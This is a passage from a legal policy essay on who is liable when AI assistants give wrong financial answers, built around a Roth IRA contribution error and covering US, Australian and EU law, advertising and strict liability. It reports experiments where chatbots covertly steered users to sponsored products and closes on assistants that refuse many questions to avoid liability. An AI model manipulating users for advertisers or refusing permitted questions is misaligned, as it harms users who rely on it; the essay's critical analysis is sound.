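
The publisher's exclusion fits no better. After *Lowe*, it covers communications that are entirely impersonal. An answer based on a user's own debts and savings is plainly personal, even if she typed in the details herself. An assistant that knows nothing about the user and summarises the arguments for and against a fund is much closer to a newsletter, but it writes its answer on request, so it may not meet the requirement of "regular" circulation.

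The Act's wording therefore seems to cover an assistant that recommends particular funds to a paying user based on her accounts, but probably not one that only explains what an index fund is. Most use falls between the two, and a single conversation can move from one to the other in two sentences.

A disclaimer that the answer is "not financial advice" would not change the result, because the definition depends on what the company does and how it is paid. The developer could reduce its risk by training the assistant not to recommend particular securities or categories of securities. It could also register with the SEC as an internet adviser, but it would then owe each client a fiduciary duty.

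The main benefit for users would be that the SEC could act against careless falsehoods under section 206(2). Like Schwab's clients, users could not claim damages under that section. They might recover a few $20 subscription payments by cancelling the contract, but that would be little help to someone who lost $5,000 on a bad recommendation. The developer would also argue that a licensing requirement violates the First Amendment. Justice White's test in *Lowe* would favour the government if the assistant exercised judgment in light of a particular client's needs.

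### The SEC, FINRA, Australia and the European Union

American regulators have mostly addressed the firms they already supervise, and have warned investors about AI tools from other sources. In January 2024, FINRA, the SEC and the state regulators' association told investors not to rely solely on AI-generated information when making investment decisions. In June 2024, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. A broker's chatbot has to meet the same communications standards as the broker's staff. FINRA has no authority over developers that are not brokers.

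The definitions of advice differ between countries, so the same answer could need a licence in one and not in another.

| Law | What counts as advice | Does it have to be personal? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, for companies without authorisation | Advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment | No |
| United States | Advice about securities, for compensation and as a business | No, but the law excludes genuine impersonal publications |
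| Australia | A recommendation or opinion intended to influence a decision about a financial product | No, but personal advice carries stricter duties |
| European Union | A recommendation about particular transactions in financial instruments | Yes |

Australian law is the broadest of these. Its definition of "financial product" covers pensions, insurance and bank deposits as well as investments, and a business generally needs a licence to give even general advice. Advice becomes personal if the provider has considered the customer's goals, finances or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect it to have done so.

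The High Court of Australia applied that test to Westpac in 2021. Its staff had phoned customers and encouraged them to move their pension savings into Westpac accounts, after saying at the start of the calls that any advice would be general. The court held that the advice was personal anyway, because customers could reasonably expect the bank to have taken their circumstances into account. An assistant with access to a user's accounts would be in much the same position, however often it described its answers as general information. Its developer could still argue that it only supplied facts, or that it did not carry on a financial services business in Australia.

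The European Union defines advice more narrowly. Under MiFID II, its main investment law, advice is a personal recommendation, one that the provider presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. A recommendation to the public does not count. An assistant that gives every user the same opinion of a share would probably fall outside the definition, but one that recommends a particular fund after looking at a user's accounts could fall within it.

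The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, warned investors in March 2025 about relying on public AI tools. In May 2024 it had told authorised firms that their management is responsible for how they use AI, including when staff use tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. The EU's AI Act adds little on this point because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

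## Which rules fit a general-purpose assistant

Many questions about money do not ask for investment advice. Suppose a 35-year-old American has already paid $7,500 for 2026 into a Roth IRA, a retirement account whose growth is normally tax-free. She asks a chatbot whether she can open a second one with another company and pay in another $7,500. The chatbot answers that the $7,500 annual limit applies to each account separately.

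In fact, the limit covers all her accounts together. She opens the second account, and neither company knows about the other. She owes US tax of 6 percent on the extra $7,500, or $450, for each year she leaves it there. She contributes the full amount for 2027 as usual and discovers the mistake in early 2028. By then she owes $900.

Her loss is the same wherever she asked, but her legal position depends on who was running the chatbot. There are four possibilities:

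- A registered robo-adviser offers the chatbot in its app.
- A start-up sells retirement guidance through the chatbot, using a model from a larger developer.
- A developer offers a general-purpose assistant for $20 a month.
- A developer offers a free assistant and shows her a brokerage's advertisement for a new Roth IRA below the answer.

### Carelessness without a fiduciary duty

The robo-adviser has the weakest defense. Its fiduciary duty covers advice about which accounts to open, and the SEC can use section 206(2) against careless statements that mislead clients. The SEC would be very unlikely to bring a case over one $900 loss. It would be more interested in whether the firm had written procedures for checking what its chatbot says about tax. Wealthfront lacked such procedures for its claims about wash sales. The client would have to sue under state law to recover her $900.

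The start-up is in much the same position if it recommends securities for a fee, even if it never registered, because the Investment Advisers Act defines advisers by what they do. If it only answers questions about tax and pensions, it is probably not an adviser, in which case it owes her no more than the developer of a general-purpose assistant does.

That leaves the ordinary law of negligence, under which it is harder to recover for a purely financial loss than for an injury. The main American rule is section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that many state courts follow. It applies to anyone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". The supplier must pay for the financial loss of a person who justifiably relied on the information, even if the supplier was not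 a fiduciary and did not mean to deceive.

Applied to the $20 assistant, the rule raises several questions:

- **Business interest.** The developer earns a subscription, which should be enough. Advertising revenue probably would be too.
- **Business transaction.** She was arranging her own savings. A court that read this phrase narrowly could dismiss her claim here.
- **Intended audience.** The rule protects only the person, or the limited group, whom the supplier means to guide.
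- **Care.** She has to show what the developer should have done differently.
- **Reliance.** The developer will point to its warnings.
- **Loss.** She can claim the $900, but not the tax-free growth she had expected on the extra money.

Courts limit who can sue over careless statements because those statements can reach anyone. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a New York court held that a subscriber could not sue over an inaccurate report on Dow Jones's online news service, because his relationship with the company was much like a newspaper reader's.

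The developer could argue that its users are also strangers to it, but the user seems to have the better argument. Dow Jones sent the same report to every subscriber, whereas the assistant wrote its answer for one person, about a deposit she had just described. Only she was likely to rely on it, so Cardozo's worry about an unlimited class has less force. American appeals courts do not appear to have ruled on the question.

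| Where she asked | Whom she would sue | That company's duty | Her main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser | The robo-adviser | Fiduciary duty | She cannot claim damages under section 206 |
| Start-up | The start-up | Fiduciary duty if it advises on securities for pay, otherwise ordinary care | It may have no money |
| $20 assistant | The developer | Ordinary care, if a court applies section 552 | Proving carelessness and justified reliance |
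| Free assistant with advertising | The developer | Ordinary care, if a court applies section 552 | The same, and she cannot tell whether the advertiser affected the answer |

### What a careful developer would have done

Neither Moffatt's case nor Walters's established what a careful developer would do. Legal scholars and AI researchers have suggested ways to define care.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should hold the people who build and use AI to objective standards of conduct, because the programs have no intentions to examine. They compare a language model that defames someone to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, since a model does not research a topic the way a person does. A developer's duties would include choosing training material carefully, filtering harmful output, testing thoroughly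 and updating the system as problems appear.

The Roth IRA limit changes from year to year, so a careful developer might have the assistant look it up before answering. The developer could also test the assistant on questions about people with several accounts. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. The robo-adviser would therefore still owe its clients a fiduciary's care.

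*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed judging the statement itself, regardless of why the system made it. AI systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Applying this standard would mean considering what information the system had, what AI of the time could understand, and how much certainty the subject requires.

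They considered requiring AI to be honest, meaning that it never asserts anything it does not believe, but thought this would not be enough. Nobody can reliably tell what a model believes, and an honesty rule could reward developers whose models came to believe convenient falsehoods. They compared this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be untrue. AXA Rosenberg's staff were in a similar position when they reassured clients without knowing about the coding error.

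The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the developer tested its assistant thoroughly, and the assistant answers the Roth IRA question correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, but the woman receives the one wrong answer. Ayres and Balkin would probably excuse the developer because it designed the assistant with reasonable care. Evans and colleagues would consider the answer she received a negligent falsehood, since an assistant that is right 9,999 times could clearly have recognised the error.

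For simple facts, the standard in *Truthful AI* comes close to strict liability. The paper proposes softening it by making sanctions depend heavily on how severe a falsehood was, and would also let evaluators consider a system's average performance. It predicts that the standard will rise as AI improves, so a mistake that was excusable in GPT-3, the paper's main example in 2021, would be much harder to excuse in an assistant sold in 2026.

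A court applying section 552 would be closer to Ayres and Balkin's approach, because it would have to decide whether the company was careless. But the test in *Truthful AI* could still help her prove her case. If she put the same question to five competing assistants and all five answered correctly, she would have some evidence of what a competent developer could achieve.

### Whether an error rate counts as knowledge

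Some rules, such as section 206(1) and the actual-malice rule in defamation, require knowledge or recklessness. Every large developer knows that its models make mistakes, and some publish tests that measure how often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model launched in September, includes a section on hallucinations (invented statements) in cases that users had flagged. OpenAI's October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same section for a later model.

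An overall error rate is weak evidence that a developer knew about the false Roth IRA answer, because it doesn't identify any particular falsehood. A rate based on flagged conversations is also a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary ones, since users flag answers they think went wrong. The flags themselves are better evidence of what the developer knew. If 40 users had reported the claim that each account has its own limit, the developer would have had much the same warning that Starbuck says he gave Google. Starbuck must also prove what particular people knew. That may be easier where engineers have turned users' reports into a test, because someone must have chosen the cases.

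| What the developer knows | What this could support |
|---|---|
| Its model sometimes makes mistakes | Little on its own |
| The model is wrong on 1 percent of questions about savings limits | Negligence, if the developer could have reduced the errors at reasonable cost |
| Several users have reported this exact error | Negligence, and perhaps recklessness if responsible staff ignored them |
| Staff have confirmed the error and left it in place | Scienter, as with Rosenberg |

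Even a low error rate matters when an assistant has a very large number of users. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Suppose one in 10,000 of them asks about a savings limit, 1 percent of those get a wrong answer, and a tenth of those act on it and lose $900 each. Then 120 people a week would lose a total of $108,000. The developer could be almost certain that these losses were happening, even though it couldn't identify anyone affected.

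Ayres and Balkin cite a rule of tort law that treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain. Taken literally, the rule would make the developer's errors intentional, but it would also mean that carmakers intend road accidents. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* avoids this by suggesting that courts limit the rule to harm to a particular victim or a small group in one place. Statistical knowledge of errors is therefore more useful in a negligence case, where it helps show how much loss a fix would prevent. A developer would struggle to justify not having the assistant consult a government web page if doing so could prevent most of a $108,000 weekly loss.

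Developers might respond to this approach by testing less, since a company that never tests for errors on savings limits will have no damaging error rate on record. Negligence law partly addresses this, because failing to test can itself be careless, as it was at Aegon. Courts could go further and treat published testing as evidence of care, if the developer acted on the results.

Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies of their own. Their approach seems better suited to an agent that misleads someone over many steps than to one that gives a single wrong number.

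### Promises and warnings

The rule on false promises carries over unchanged to all four companies, because people write such promises in advance and can check them. A developer that called its assistant "always accurate" would be making an absolute promise, as Wealthfront did, and would know when it published the promise that it was false. If its tests found one wrong answer in 1,000, it could truthfully say that the assistant had answered 99.9 percent of its test questions correctly.

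Developers more often encourage reliance in vaguer terms. OpenAI's launch page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, says users can "delegate tasks with greater confidence", and one of its demonstrations shows the model filling in a Form 1040, the main American income tax return. The word "greater" compares Astra with earlier models, and the claim may well be true. But a developer that advertises this way will find it harder to argue that no reasonable person would trust its assistant on a tax question.

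A standard warning that the assistant can make mistakes is true but gives the user little help. Suppose the assistant answers 100 tax questions and gets one wrong. If all 100 answers carry the same warning, the user can't tell which one to check. If the assistant instead marks five answers as uncertain, and the wrong one is among them, the user can find the error by checking those five.

Confidence scores like this are part of a broader proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*. They think "careless speech", answers that sound plausible and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or bias, will gradually damage science, education and shared knowledge, even if each error is small. They would require developers to align models better with the truth. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this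 would include being open about training data and a model's limits, explaining how they adjust it, and building in fact checking and confidence scores.

The woman can point to a $900 loss, but careless speech may do harm without costing any one person enough to justify a lawsuit. A duty aimed at the whole system would address that kind of harm, but it would not necessarily get her money back.

The robo-adviser cannot use a general warning to escape its fiduciary duty. For the other three companies, the warning matters mainly to whether she was justified in relying on the answer. Ayres and Balkin would still hold a developer liable for failing to design its product with reasonable care, because a warning does not excuse that failure in product liability law. Only a warning that the limit covers all her accounts together would clearly have helped her, and a developer that knew enough to write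 it could have corrected the answer instead.

### When advertisers pay for the assistant

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced plans to test ads for adults in the United States on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans would stay ad-free. OpenAI would label the ads clearly and place them below the answers, and it promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

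The business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than 100,000 advertisers had used it by late October, up from 20,000 two months earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allows approved American companies to advertise brokerages, deposit accounts, credit cards, mortgages and financial planning, among other products. It bans advertisements for debt settlement and credit repair. OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. The brokerage's advertisement below the woman's answer is therefore quite realistic.

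In April OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations that involve medical, legal or financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Yet in August OpenAI was still telling readers, in a February announcement it had updated three times, that advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics". Betterment had similarly changed how often it scanned accounts and left the old description online. OpenAI could answer that its detailed policy page was correct, but ordinary users are more likely to read an announcement than a policy for advertisers.

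The promise that advertising does not influence answers is as absolute as Wealthfront's, so a single proven exception would make it false. It also concerns a conflict of interest that users cannot check. In the example, the false answer benefits the brokerage by persuading the woman to open a second account, but this could be a coincidence. To find out, the developer could ask the assistant the same question 10,000 times with the advertisement available and 10,000 times without it. If the assistant gave 100 wrong answers in each set, the results would support the promise. If it gave 160 with the advertisement and 100 without, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

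Evans and colleagues warned that a developer who trains a system to win clicks might teach it to tell falsehoods that attract them, without realising it. The SEC's withdrawn proposal would have covered unintended conflicts of interest like this, but only at brokers and advisers.

Experiments suggest a slanted assistant could be very persuasive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 people choose a book from an online catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2 percent chose one, compared with 22.4 percent of those who saw them placed in search results. Most people did not notice that the chatbot was steering them. Labelling books "Sponsored" made no significant difference.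 When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than 10 percent of people detected them.

These results cast doubt on disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. Plain disclosure might have been enough in Schwab's case, but a label may help much less if the assistant keeps arguing for the sponsored product. The results do not show that ChatGPT's current advertisements have the same effect, because OpenAI places them outside the answer, while the chatbots in the experiment did the selling themselves. People may also be more careful with retirement savings than with a free book.

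Users may have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products. Adding a short request to the user's question removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Few people will know to add this request, but a developer could make a neutral comparison the default.

The fiduciary duty to disclose conflicts does not apply to a developer that is not an adviser. The FTC could still act if the developer broke a promise about advertising or disguised an advertisement as an ordinary answer. The decision against Trivago shows that a ban on misleading conduct can also cover undisclosed ranking by payment, even where there is no fiduciary duty. The evidence favors banning paid persuasion within an answer over requiring its disclosure.

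### Dividing the loss between developer, deployer and user

If the woman asked the start-up's chatbot, several mistakes could have led to the false answer. The start-up might have given the model a guide that contained the error. It might have turned off web search to save money. Or the start-up might have set the model up sensibly, and the model still got the limit wrong.

She cannot tell which of these happened, so it makes sense for the start-up to compensate her in every case and then recover what it can from the developer. Financial regulators already hold authorised firms responsible for AI they buy from others, and Air Canada was held liable for what its chatbot said without anyone asking who had built it. Ayres and Balkin would base each company's duty on whether it trained the original model, adapted it or offered it to the public. Evans and colleagues would generally excuse a system's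 false statement if it came from a source there was good reason to trust. On that view, the start-up would bear the loss if its own guide was wrong.

This arrangement fails if the start-up is bankrupt. She could sue the developer under section 552, but the developer never dealt with her and may not have known what the start-up was selling. Requiring deployers to carry insurance would protect her better than a complicated argument about who caused the error.

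She might bear part of the loss herself, because many American states reduce damages if the claimant was also careless. A jury that thought she was 20 percent to blame for not checking the limit would award her $720. In 2024 Ayres and Balkin thought that people who publish a model's claims about others should verify them first, because models were still too unreliable. They expected this to change once hallucinations became rare. As assistants improve, it should also become harder to blame users for believing what they say.

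Some scholars would give AI systems their own legal status. Shruti Rajagopalan considers this neither necessary nor sufficient, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She points out that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it. Gervais and Nay also prefer to attribute an AI's conduct to people or companies. They are right in the woman's case, because even if the chatbot were legally responsible for her $900, someone else would have to pay it.

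The division becomes harder if the assistant acts for her and makes the second deposit. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse to exceed the annual limit if it knew what the limit was, but it would still make the deposit and break the rule if it wrongly believed that each account had its own limit.

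### Why the EU's strict liability does not cover her loss

Under strict liability, she would not have to prove carelessness. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI. If a defective program injures someone, the company that made it must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. But a European saver who lost €900 because of a similar false answer would get nothing under the Directive.

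The reason is that the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

A victim who suffers injury, property damage or data loss can also claim the financial losses that follow from it. For example, if a faulty savings app deleted a user's personal tax records and she paid an accountant €300 to reconstruct them, she could claim the €300. A tax penalty after a false answer does not follow from any of these harms. It is what lawyers call "pure economic loss", which, according to the Directive's introductory text, should not by itself trigger liability.

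She would also face the objection that information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a painful reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the physical paper. That case arose under the old directive, but the new one also states that information is not a product. The saver could reply that the defect was in the software that generated the answer. Even if she won that argument, the directive would not cover her kind of loss.

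American law has similar limits. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia could not sue the publisher under product liability law. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to produce the intended result might also be a product. But American product liability law also generally excludes pure economic loss.

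The Directive leaves national laws on contracts and negligence in place, so the European saver may still have a claim under those laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some of these cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

A company can still accept strict liability voluntarily. American tax-software companies such as Intuit promise to pay penalties and interest that result from errors in their calculations. A developer could offer subscribers the same guarantee for a narrow set of facts, such as annual savings limits. This would fit the $20 assistant better than the free one because the subscription price could cover the guarantee's cost.

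### Who would check the answers, and the main objections

Lawsuits are a poor way to find errors that cost each user a few hundred dollars. In *Regulating Robo Advice*, Baker and Dellaert (2018) wanted regulators to examine automated advisers directly, for competence and suitability as well as honesty. They argued that consumers cannot judge an adviser by its recommendations, since they need its help to judge those recommendations. They thought a well-designed system could be more competent than most human advisers and as honest as the best of them. But people design these systems, so regulators cannot assume the systems are honest.

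Baker and Dellaert defined a robo-adviser broadly, as any automated service that ranks financial products or matches consumers to them on a personalised basis, including services funded by advertising. An assistant that recommends a particular Roth IRA provider to a user could fall within this definition, though one that only states the annual contribution limit probably would not.

Their strongest argument concerns scale. One faulty system can mislead far more people than one bad human adviser, but a regulator can also test one system far more cheaply than inspect thousands of advisers. For example, a regulator could ask every major assistant for the Roth IRA limit 1,000 times and publish the results. Evans and colleagues proposed similar institutions, some to certify systems before release and others to judge complaints afterwards.

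Under any such scheme, someone has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that governments or other powerful groups might capture the institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. They suggested penalising only clear falsehoods, keeping judgments open to revision, and allowing an AI to defend any view if it expresses suitable doubt. These safeguards suit savings limits, which the tax authority publishes, but they are less reassuring for disputed subjects, especially now that the American government has claimed an interest in defining a model's "truthful outputs". Wachter and colleagues would rely on open, democratic processes, which could help decide which sources an assistant should trust but can't determine facts such as the Roth IRA limit.

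Another objection is that liability would chill speech. The law often protects innocent mistakes because people might otherwise keep quiet about matters of public importance. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They add that once a public figure has proved actual malice, courts do not excuse the defamation just because other people wanted to hear it. Their reply is convincing about the program but less so about the company behind it, which can withdraw a service for fear of liability. That risk is smallest for plain facts, such as a savings limit. The Seventh Circuit accepted a negligence standard for this kind of statement in futures law.

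Companies could also protect themselves by making their assistants too cautious. Evans and colleagues expected users to choose assistants that gave fewer caveats. That preference will not be enough to prevent excessive caution if each extra warning costs the developer nothing and lowers its risk of being sued.

Suppose one assistant answers 1,000 questions about savings limits and gets five wrong, while another refuses 400 of them and gets one wrong. Under negligence law, five people could have a claim over the first assistant's answers and one over the second's. The 400 people turned away would have no claim, although some of them will guess and pay a penalty anyway. A regulator that tests assistants could count refusals as well as errors, which would stop developers from improving their scores by refusing to answer.
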